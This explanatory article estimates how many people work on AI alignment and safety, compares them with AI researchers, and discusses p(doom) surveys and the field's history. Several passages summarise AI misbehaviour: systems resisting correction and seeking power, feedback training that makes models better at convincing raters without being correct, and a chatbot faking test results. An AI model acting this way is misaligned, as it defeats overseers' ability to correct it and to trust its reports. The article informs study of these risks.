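# How many people work on AI alignment, who worries about existential risk from AI, and how much their views should count

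## Who belongs to the alignment community, and with whom is it compared?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems, including future ones more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend. Between a few hundred and a few thousand people do this work, depending on who is counted. Many of them think that failure could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Governments and journalists often consult them as the experts on that danger. Critics reply that people who weren't already worried were unlikely to join the field. Judging between these views requires knowing who belongs to the community and which other groups make a fair comparison.

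### The worry, and why others reject it

The argument for worry starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the next steps. A system with a slightly wrong goal would find some intermediate aims useful whatever the goal was: staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping the goal as it is. It would therefore resist correction, and it would succeed if it had become far better than people at planning and persuasion, perhaps by improving its own design. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) relies less on rapid self-improvement and breaks the case into six claims about the years to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable,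 make plans and understand what power would do for them; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging effects; (5) this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. None of these steps requires the machines to be conscious or to hate anyone.

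Plenty of people who know the field find this unconvincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) says that some experts expect AI systems never to acquire the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies should build up resilience, and that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse. Other critics, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, say that talk of future catastrophe distracts from misinformation, biased outputs and lost privacy, and that it suits the companies selling the technology. One can hold that view and still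 grant that the risk is real. Swoboda and colleagues answer that there is no evidence that extinction talk caused the investment boom, and that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

### Existential risk and p(doom)

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which may well include a world in which people live on under machines they can never again overrule. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction, because most of the debate is about extinction. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate existential from catastrophic risk. A catastrophe in their sense strikes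 roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, as the Black Death did in Europe. Writers on both sides of the debate switch between these meanings, often within a single article.

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's was about 5 percent in 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. His estimate covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned systems seeking power, and only up to 2070. Someone who also counts engineered pandemics, or who sets no end date, should give a higher number even if they agree with him about everything.

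Multiplying the probabilities widens the differences further. Suppose each of six steps has a 60 percent chance of holding, given the steps before it (these are not Carlsmith's own figures). The probability that all six hold is then 0.6 to the sixth power, or just under 5 percent. At 70 percent a step, it is about 12 percent. Two people who would agree about nearly everything in conversation can thus report p(doom)s that differ by more than a factor of two.

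### Alignment, AI safety and AI ethics

Alignment researchers study why AI systems learn the wrong goals and how to prevent this in systems where the mistake would do serious harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit the training data but was still wrong.

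AI safety is the wider field of technical and policy work on preventing serious harm from AI, and alignment is one part of it. In 2025 several companies tested whether their new models could help a novice make a biological weapon, could not rule it out, and released the models with extra safeguards. That is safety work, but the main worry is that a model would help a malicious user, rather than that it would disobey.

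AI ethics deals mainly with the harm that current systems do to particular people, and with who is responsible for it. In a typical case, a bank's scoring model rejects applicants from one neighbourhood more often than it should. The model may be doing exactly what the bank intended, in which case aligning it better with the bank's wishes would not help the applicants. An ethics researcher asks how history shaped the data, who can appeal, and whose interests the bank's objective served.

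AI safety and AI ethics overlap more as subjects than as research communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The divide may be less sharp than this figure suggests. The map covers authors with at least two papers, and about half of them had keywords from both fields in their work, although a single keyword from the other field was enough to put an author in the mixed group.

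### The groups

Most arguments about who worries and who does not involve six populations.

| Group | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| People working directly on aligning superhuman systems | Researchers studying how to keep AI systems more capable than their overseers to what people intend |
| AI safety workers | The researchers above, plus people working on misuse, testing, security and AI policy |
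| Staff of AI companies | Everyone at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from safety researchers to sales staff |
| AI researchers at large | People who publish or work in machine learning, most of them not on safety |
| Forecasters | People who practise predicting events; superforecasters among them have a record of unusual accuracy on questions that time has since settled |
| The public | Everyone; in practice, a sample of adults, often from one country |

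The people working to align superhuman systems are all AI safety workers, but the other specialised groups overlap only partly. An alignment researcher at Anthropic is a safety worker, an AI company employee and an AI researcher, while a policy analyst at a think tank may be only a safety worker. The specialists whose opinion is in dispute are the safety workers whose main job is to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from AI, through either technical or policy work.

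The smallest group is the hardest to define. Engineers who use human ratings to make a chatbot follow instructions are doing alignment by any ordinary definition, and their work also improves the product their employer sells. It is less clear whether they are working on how to align superhuman systems. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, this kind of feedback made AI systems better at convincing human raters that an answer was correct, without making the answers correct more often. When systems know more than their raters, the gap between convincing them and being correct becomes the main difficulty. A count of everyone who trains chatbots on human feedback will therefore be much larger than a count of people working on what to do when that feedback fails.

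### Working on it, worrying about it, having studied it

A person can easily work on alignment, worry about existential risk or know the arguments without doing the other two, though people tend to treat all three as the same. An engineer can work on aligning a chatbot without ever having thought about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who spent his career on neural networks rather than safety, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, but his public worry does not make him an alignment researcher. The same is true of most of the academics and executives who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on the risk of extinction published in May 2023.

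Studying the case for AI risk doesn't reliably make people worry about it, either. Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it, so they almost certainly know the case for concern. They have also debated it with members of the AI Futures Project, a group that takes superintelligence very seriously and disputes six of their theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Rose Hadshar examined the evidence for Carlsmith's argument claim by claim in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes her as finding it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

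The number of people who work on AI safety is a poor guide to how many people worry about existential risk from AI. Surveys can ask about that worry directly, but they don't show how many respondents have examined the reasons for it.

### Where the community came from

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the development of AI. He came to fear what AI might do, and from 2005 the institute worked on the risks instead. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Many of the alignment community's early recruits were rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong to practise clearer reasoning, or effective altruists,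 who look for ways to use their money or careers to do the most good.

Academic and company teams formed in the mid-2010s. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and in January 2015 AI researchers met in Puerto Rico for a conference on safety, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats as a landmark. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated the philosophers' concern as engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley that August, and OpenAI and DeepMind built safety teams in the same period. In 2021 the field was still small enough that it had no independent conference, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021).

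Governments became involved in 2023. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November and set up what is now its AI Security Institute. The summit led to the international report that Bengio chairs.

Critics emphasise these origins. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, traces the field to transhumanism, the hope of remaking humanity through technology, and concludes that its founders took "alignment" to mean steering superintelligence towards a posthuman utopia. The field does have transhumanist roots, but Carlsmith's argument does not depend on them, since anyone who wants people to go on running their own affairs has reason to mind losing that control. A more measured criticism concerns the community's habits. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found close-knit networks, shared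 jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a danger that everyone ends up thinking alike. The membership has broadened since the early years, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes an expansion into technical governance and system safety, partly in response to such critics.

### Median and mean

Researchers who ask a group for its p(doom) usually report a median or a mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose nine people answer 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 65 and 90 percent. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, here 5 percent. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, here 180 divided by 9, or 20 percent. Seven of the nine gave a single-digit answer, and nobody gave one close to 20. If the two most worried people both moved to 100 percent, the mean would rise to 25 percent and the median would stay at 5.

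Both figures are valid, but the median is the better guide to what a typical member of the group thinks. The mean suits someone who wants to give every respondent's probability equal weight in their own estimate, though a few people can then move that estimate a long way. The choice also matters when groups overlap. A handful of specialists with high estimates, answering a survey of AI researchers at large, would barely shift its median but could raise its mean noticeably. The mean and median are especially likely to differ for estimates of unlikely disasters, because no answer can fall below zero. With a median of 5 percent, the less worried half can differ from it by at most 5 points, and the more worried half by as much as 95.

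## How many people work on AI alignment?

Nobody knows exactly how many people work on AI alignment, because the job requires no licence and the AI companies that employ many of the researchers decline to say how many they have. In the most detailed public count, AI safety as a whole had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE. The real total is probably higher. Far fewer people are trying to align superintelligent systems in particular, and reasonable estimates range from a dozen or so to a few hundred.

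### Counting by organisation

Stephen McAleese published that count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He looked for AI safety organisations using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training programme, gave him further data. For each technical organisation, McAleese recorded the founding year, any closing year, and the main line of research. To estimate FTEs, he checked the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess".

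The technical list adds up to 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations. McAleese's first version had 620 at 68, partly because it listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, at 10 and 40 FTEs. After a reader spotted this, he replaced the two entries with a single one of 30. Most of the organisations are very small, and the average is nine FTEs. Six of them make up about a third of the total: Britain's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR, which tests what AI systems can do (31), Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each), and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models (29). Sixteen university groups account for about another 130 FTEs.

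McAleese's other list covers policy research, governance and advocacy. It has 489 FTEs at 45 organisations, the largest being the European AI Office with 50 and the Centre for the Governance of AI with 40. He later raised the totals in his text to 500 FTEs at 49 organisations. In a 2022 post, he counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

### How fast the field is growing

McAleese also estimated the number of technical FTEs in every year from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the estimates best, with growth of 21 percent a year. At this rate the number of FTEs doubles about every 3.6 years. The number of technical organisations grew slightly faster, at 24 percent a year.

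McAleese estimated each organisation's size only for 2025 and assumed it had been that size since its founding, so the yearly figures behind the curve are not real headcounts. For example, Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it opened. The total rises from 56 technical FTEs in 2015 to 108 in 2016 because five groups are added in 2016 at their 2025 size. One reader who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI at the time, and McAleese agreed that his figure for that year was too high.

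Under this assumption, the estimated size of the field can grow only when someone founds a new organisation. If Anthropic had five safety researchers in 2021 and 40 in 2025, the curve would show 40 throughout. This makes the estimates for the early years too high and the estimated growth rate probably too low.

Other ways of calculating growth from the same material give different answers. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 have 386 technical FTEs between them, not counting later closures, and going from 386 to 604 in three years means growth of 16 percent a year. Starting from McAleese's original 2022 count of 300 gives 26 percent. But that count included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees from outside the listed organisations, whom the 2025 list leaves out. Without them the rise is from about 220 to 604, or 40 percent a year, and some of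 that must come from McAleese finding organisations he had missed. The field has clearly grown quickly since 2022, but I would not plan around the 21 percent figure.

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20 percent fewer than the 604 he later found. Growth may have sped up, or he may have searched harder, since the old model was based on a shorter list. His figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

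The non-technical numbers are even harder to interpret. McAleese found that a straight line fitted them well, yet he also gives a growth rate of about 30 percent a year. Percentage growth falls over time on a straight line, so the 30 percent must be some kind of average. Going from 100 to 500 in three years would take 71 percent a year. Some of that rise is real, because 85 of the FTEs are at the European AI Office and the British and American institutes, government bodies that didn't exist in 2022. As a check that doesn't depend on his lists, McAleese also counted the researchers who used the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar, and found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 by 2025. But researchers choose their own tags, and this one probably became more attractive after ChatGPT.

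### Who is missing, and who may not belong

McAleese mostly counted the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, although he meant to measure the field. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley raised this objection, and McAleese accepted it. An academic who spends half her time testing language models on standard benchmarks and half developing new alignment methods should add 0.5 to the total, but she adds nothing if she describes herself as a language model researcher and her department has no safety group. Some academics work on safety full time without using the label.

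The same researcher pointed out that McAleese had listed the Berkeley centre at 10 FTEs when it had about 18. He also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The technical list has only one group in mainland China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. That is almost certainly too low for a country with so much AI research, but estimating the real number would require reading many Chinese lab pages.

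Another reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all gone up between his two posts. The 2016 figure went from under 50 to over 100. The reader suggested that McAleese may keep discovering people who had been in the field for years, in which case he is probably missing a similar share today, and the true number is 50 to 100 percent higher. That would mean about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

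I find this only half convincing as an argument about 2025.

 

Much of the revision came from a change of method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation began with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had been its current size from the start, which raises the estimate for every past year even if he found no one new. But he also included more organisations in 2025, and that part of the revision suggests that others are still missing.

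The non-technical list, by contrast, counts too many people. McAleese gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 FTEs, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerns the risks of very advanced AI. The list also includes 15 FTEs each for the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly study the effects of AI on people today. Removing both institutes and three quarters of the Leverhulme entry reduces the total from 489 to about 440. A stricter reader could also question the inclusion of the European AI Office, which enforces a law covering far more than catastrophic risk. In 2022, a reader of McAleese's draft similarly argued that his count of 93 non-technical researchers should be about 55.

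### The AI companies

The technical count is most uncertain for a few big employers. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give a Bloomberg Opinion columnist their safety staffing numbers, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. According to the column, which Mint carried in March 2026, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety, a little over 3 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

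Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. Its broad definition covered aligning models with human values, keeping systems secure and preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people for reporting flaws.

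Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist the estimates were too low. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many of its people spend their working day reducing risks from advanced AI, because all its key teams do safety work. OpenAI described its teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind called its team extensive. None of the three gave its own number, and xAI did not reply.

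The companies have an interest in a higher figure, but they may still be right, since an engineer who builds software for safety tests could easily appear on LinkedIn as an ordinary software engineer. Outsiders can't check the companies' objection until they publish their headcounts and the definitions they used.

McAleese had given Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, or 85 in total, and had not listed xAI. Putting Glass.ai's number in place of his gives

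604 − 85 + 373 = 892.

His uncorrected total of 620 would rise to 908. Either way, counting just four companies differently raises the estimated number of people working on technical safety worldwide by almost half.

The two counts measure different things, so 892 tests how much the total can change but is not a better estimate. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. Glass.ai also counted people who protect computer systems or look after users' mental health. It counts a fellow on a three-month contract as one person, though that fellow is a quarter of an FTE over the year. Glass.ai also searched about six months later, at companies that were hiring quickly.

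Even so, McAleese's figures for the companies look low. He conceded that he might be underestimating them, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. One of his readers put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Teams at these companies can also disappear quickly. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling superintelligent systems and dissolved it within a year. The team had about 20 members at one point.

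### Wider estimates and the training programmes

80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, published its own estimates in January 2023. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, Benjamin Hilton estimated that around 400 people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. This matches McAleese's 2022 count almost exactly, although both counts covered the same small field and probably many of the same organisations. Hilton thought another 800 or so people worked in complementary roles, which would triple the total, but he was highly uncertain about that figure.

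80,000 Hours' current figure is higher. Its *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI, which include misuse and extreme concentrations of power as well as misalignment. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, wrote in a comment on his newsletter that he was fairly confident that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, were working on misalignment alone. He relied on his knowledge of the organisations and gave no list. His estimate still deserves some weight because he knows the field well. He also has no obvious reason to exaggerate its size, since 80,000 Hours recruits people to work on AI risk partly by telling them how few others do.

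If Todd is right, McAleese missed more than half of the people working on misalignment. A good recount could show whether he did, but nobody seems to have published one in 2026. Todd says 80,000 Hours commissioned newer, still unpublished estimates from a superforecaster.

Training programmes are another reason to suspect that the field is larger than McAleese's count, or soon will be. Most newcomers to technical safety research now start with a fellowship, working on a project under a more experienced researcher. By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete such fellowships this year, and many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Another 15 to 20 programmes train perhaps several hundred people a year for policy and governance work.

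These numbers are large compared with a technical field of about 600. Growth of 21 percent would add only 127 FTEs in a year. If one in ten of 2,000 fellows took a job that McAleese would count, the field would gain 200 people. MATS reports that 80 percent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10 percent founded organisations in the field. At the 80 percent rate, the 2026 fellowships would produce more than 1,500 new safety workers.

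That is very unlikely. MATS is among the most prestigious programmes, and short or remote fellowships probably place far fewer of their fellows. Some people take two fellowships in a row and are counted twice. Many organisations also have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they hire only the few candidates who can already work alone. A large share of this year's fellows will probably not find a permanent place in the field. Even so, the dropout rate would have to be extraordinarily high to keep growth down to 127 people a year.

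### How many work on superintelligence?

Most of the people counted so far do not work mainly on how to align a system far more capable than its makers. In *PSA* (June 2026), Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, who both work on AI safety, tried to make this more widely known. They wrote the post quickly, after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community did this work. They originally wrote in the title that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later changed this to almost nobody is "directly working on superintelligent alignment", and called the first version unnecessarily provocative.

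Nguyen and Barnett list only a few groups and people who work directly on alignment: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing a theoretical research programme devised by Paul Christiano; probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered people at universities or working alone. The DeepMind researchers work on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals, or on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge a question too hard to answer unaided. The list ends with two question marks. Nguyen and Barnett count most other safety work as indirect help, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, writing policy, or designing controls that would limit the damage from a misaligned system. They say that this may be the right way to divide the work,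 and that neither of them works on alignment.

They give no total, but McAleese's list allows a rough guess. It has 4 FTEs at ARC and a combined 8 at three active agent foundations groups, or 12 in total. Adding Sequent, the DeepMind researchers and the people working alone might bring the number to a few dozen.

Several commenters on the post objected that this leaves out too much. One of them, whom another commenter identified as Christiano himself, estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including research on how to supervise models that are hard to check, how honesty carries over from training to new situations, and what happens inside a model. Many of these researchers hope to align systems slightly more capable than people and then use those systems to help align the next ones. The commenter acknowledged that such methods might fail if AI improved very rapidly,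 and called ARC's work some of the most promising on methods that would hold at any level of capability, but still thought that dismissing the gradual approach would be a huge mistake. If the commenter was Christiano, he was arguing for a broader definition than one that singles out his own research programme.

Another commenter asked why ARC's ambitious attempt to understand neural networks should count when similar work on current models does not, since working with a current model seemed enough to disqualify a researcher. Someone else replied that methods for today's systems often work only because those systems are weak, and that researchers judged on making current products behave will naturally choose those methods.

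Suppose a team trains a chatbot to admit when it has faked a test result. The method may work only while people can check the results, or it may make the model more honest in general, which would still help with a superintelligent system. The team may not know which is true, so nobody can reliably classify its work in advance.

One commenter distinguished between alignment methods that would work at any level of capability and methods that would work on the earliest superintelligent systems. The second kind could be much easier to develop, and might be enough if those systems had time to work out how to align their successors. Much of the disagreement about how many people work on alignment comes from this difference. Someone who thinks only a method for every level of capability is enough can reasonably count a few dozen people, while someone who expects to solve alignment in stages should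 count a few hundred.

McAleese's list is consistent with the larger figure. Of its 604 FTEs, 139 are at organisations he classes under evaluations, security, control, forecasting or lock-in risk. Another 78 are at MATS, Constellation, Apart Research and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which mainly train or host researchers. The remaining 387 are at groups that could plausibly be doing alignment research, though some of them also study other topics, such as jailbreaks (tricks users use to get a model to ignore its rules).

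The table below gives a range for each definition. It mixes FTEs with headcounts and 2025 figures with 2026 figures, so only large differences are meaningful. For AI safety as a whole, a total between the middle and high columns seems most likely, because McAleese probably missed many academics, Chinese researchers and company staff.

| Who counts | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directly working on aligning superintelligence | About 12: ARC and the agent foundations groups on McAleese's list | A few dozen: a rough total for the groups that Nguyen and Barnett name | A few hundred: includes gradual work on current models, as in the reply to their post |
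| Technical AI safety | About 600: McAleese's corrected list | About 900: the same list with Glass.ai's figure for the companies | About 1,200: the same list doubled, the upper end of his reader's correction |
| AI safety, technical and non-technical | About 1,000: McAleese's lists without the institutes that mostly study other questions | About 1,400: his 500 non-technical FTEs plus the 900 above | A few thousand: 80,000 Hours |

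## How large is that beside AI research, the AI companies and humanity?

For every person who does technical AI safety research, between about 20 and 1,000 people do AI research. The range is wide mainly because "AI researcher" can mean someone who attends a leading conference or anyone named on a machine-learning paper. The best-known ratio, 300 alignment researchers to 100,000 machine-learning researchers, falls within this range, but it dates from 2023, and one of the numbers used to support it was wrong.

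### The ratio of 2023

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the ratio in a 2023 blog post. He wanted to correct the impression, which he had once shared, that a large, well-funded movement had the problem under control. He took the 300 from McAleese's 2022 estimate for technical AI safety. He called the 100,000 plausible but had no count to support it. He pointed out that 30,000 people had attended a single conference, the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

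The figure of 30,000 almost certainly comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), an annual collection of statistics on the field, which gives ICML 29,540 attendees for 2021. According to a footnote, ICML had used session visitors as a proxy for attendees, so a person who watched several online sessions could be counted several times. In a fact sheet for its latest conference, ICML (2026) puts the 2021 attendance at 8,863. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) still uses the inflated figure and attributes the spike to the virtual format, but ICML was also virtual in 2020, when it had 10,806 attendees.

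Despite this error, 100,000 was a reasonable guess. Stanford HAI counted 88,760 attendees at 16 conferences in 2021, and the total would be about 68,000 with ICML's own number. Some people attended more than one conference, but many researchers attended none.

A more serious problem is that Aschenbrenner described these people in two different ways. In his summary they are "capabilities researchers", people who make AI systems more powerful, but further down they are everyone who works on machine learning. A hospital researcher who trains a network to find tumours in scans belongs to the larger group but does little to bring superintelligence closer. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, roughly 10 percent of English-language AI research has a medical application. The ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers was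 therefore lower than 300 to 1, though nobody knows by how much.

### How many AI researchers are there now?

Conferences publish the most precise numbers. NeurIPS (2025), the largest machine-learning conference, had about 26,382 registrants in 2025, up from 1,354 in 2010, though its separate figures for San Diego, Mexico City and online attendance add up to about 27,300. ICML had 22,789 attendees when it opened in Seoul in July 2026, including 2,333 online, and sold out its in-person places for the first time. These totals include students, recruiters and interested engineers, and leave out researchers who didn't attend.

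The number of distinct authors would be a better measure, but neither conference's fact sheet gives it. ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026. If we assume an average of five authors per submission and two submissions per author, roughly 62,000 people tried to publish there, nearly three times as many as attended.

Stanford's 2026 index used a count of people who publish AI research or file AI patents. ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) lists 220,520 such people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,500 in Germany, or 319,480 in total. The ranking comes from Zeki, a company that tracks AI researchers and inventors, according to ThePrint (2026). Since India ranks second, China must either have fewer than 50,460 or be missing from the count. So low a number is hard to believe, because researchers at Chinese organisations helped write a quarter of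 the world's English-language AI articles between 2019 and 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. The worldwide total is probably well above 319,480.

The broadest definition counts anyone who writes an article about AI. The Observatory counted 459,932 articles for China over six years, 25 percent of the total, which implies about 1.84 million articles overall, or roughly 300,000 a year. If a typical article had four authors and a typical author wrote two articles a year, about 600,000 people would publish on AI each year. With 600 people in technical safety, there would be one for every 1,000 people publishing on AI.

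The table sets the low, middle and high estimates for technical AI safety from the previous section beside each published number.

| Comparison group | Size | Low: 600 in technical safety | Middle: 900 | High: 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML attendance at opening, July 2026 | 22,789 | 1 to 38 | 1 to 25 | 1 to 19 |
| NeurIPS registrants, 2025 | 26,382 | 1 to 44 | 1 to 29 | 1 to 22 |
| Machine-learning researchers, Aschenbrenner's guess of 2023 | 100,000 | 1 to 167 | 1 to 111 | 1 to 83 |
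| AI authors and inventors in the United States, 2025 | 220,520 | 1 to 368 | 1 to 245 | 1 to 184 |
| AI authors and inventors in the United States, India and Germany, 2025 | 319,480 | 1 to 532 | 1 to 355 | 1 to 266 |
| Humanity | 8.2 billion | 1 to 13.7 million | 1 to 9.1 million | 1 to 6.8 million |

The ratios are far more extreme under narrower definitions of alignment. If only a dozen people work directly on aligning superintelligence, there are more than 8,000 machine-learning researchers for each of them, even using Aschenbrenner's guess. If the number is 300, as it could be under the more generous definition, the ratio is the same as in 2023.

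Safety research and AI research have probably grown at similar rates, but it is hard to be sure because the answer depends on which conference is used to measure AI research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people working on technical safety doubled from 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Attendance at NeurIPS rose from 15,390 to 26,382 over the same period, so there was one technical safety worker for every 51 attendees in 2022 and one for every 44 in 2025, a small improvement. Attendance at ICML would suggest that safety is falling behind, since it more than tripled between 2022 and 2026, though most of that increase came in the last year.

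### The companies, humanity and money

Safety workers are less rare inside the leading AI companies. Glass.ai counted a little over 3 percent of staff at four of them as safety workers, or about 1 employee in 30. In 2023 Aschenbrenner put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about 7 of the company's roughly 400 people, or about 1 in 57. He was counting a single team, and Glass.ai used a much broader definition, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that OpenAI's priorities changed.

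A company's employees also include lawyers and sales staff, so if most safety workers are researchers, they must make up a larger share of its researchers than of its total staff. The ratio matters most at the AI companies, because a few thousand people at a handful of firms build the most capable systems. A safety researcher who can test such a system before its release may have more influence than several who read about it afterwards.

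McAleese counts about 1,100 people working on AI safety of any kind. That is about 1 in 7.5 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or one person in a city the size of Hong Kong. Almost any specialised profession is tiny compared with humanity.

Spending would be a useful second measure, because a researcher with a large computing budget can run experiments that ten researchers without one cannot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. No comparable total seems to exist for safety spending. Adding up charitable grants would leave out the companies' own safety teams, so any ratio of AI spending to safety spending would be mostly guesswork.

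### What share of AI papers concern safety?

Safety has a much larger share of papers than of people. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research. The Observatory's *AI safety* updates the data to cover 2019 to 2024 and lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21 percent of the world total. That implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide, or 3 percent of the 1.84 million on AI. Rounding may account for part of the rise from 2 to 3 percent.

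By the same figures, safety makes up 4.5 percent of AI articles with American authors and 1.5 percent of those with Chinese authors, although China's safety output grew by 365 percent over the period and America's by 66 percent. The data cover only articles with English titles or abstracts, so the 1.5 percent may not hold for all Chinese research. The Emerging Technology Observatory says Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publications difficult to obtain.

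Most of these articles have nothing to do with superintelligence. The Emerging Technology Observatory defines AI safety research as work focused on making sure AI systems do what they are meant to do in the real world, with few harmful side effects. This includes aligning systems with human intentions, explaining their outputs, removing bias, testing, and keeping systems accurate when their input is noisy. A paper on helping a self-driving car recognise pedestrians in fog would count. But the definition tends to exclude public policy, research agendas and papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem, so it may miss some of the theorists who work most directly on superintelligence, along with most of the policy half of the field.

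Staff at Georgetown labelled a sample of articles by hand. The team then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept each rule only if at least 74 percent of the articles it picked out were about safety. They used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a model on that set, and used the model to sort the whole collection. The Observatory warns that the model sometimes marks unrelated articles as safety research and that the totals are estimates.

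A second count covers only the leading conferences. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from 2019 to mid-2026, using their titles and abstracts. Fairness, truthfulness and general reliability were separate categories, so the definition of safety was narrower than Georgetown's. Even so, 4.2 percent of the papers qualified, and the share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The overall share is larger than Georgetown's, probably because Georgetown's data include a vast number of articles that apply AI to medicine or engineering, while these conferences attract people who study AI systems themselves.

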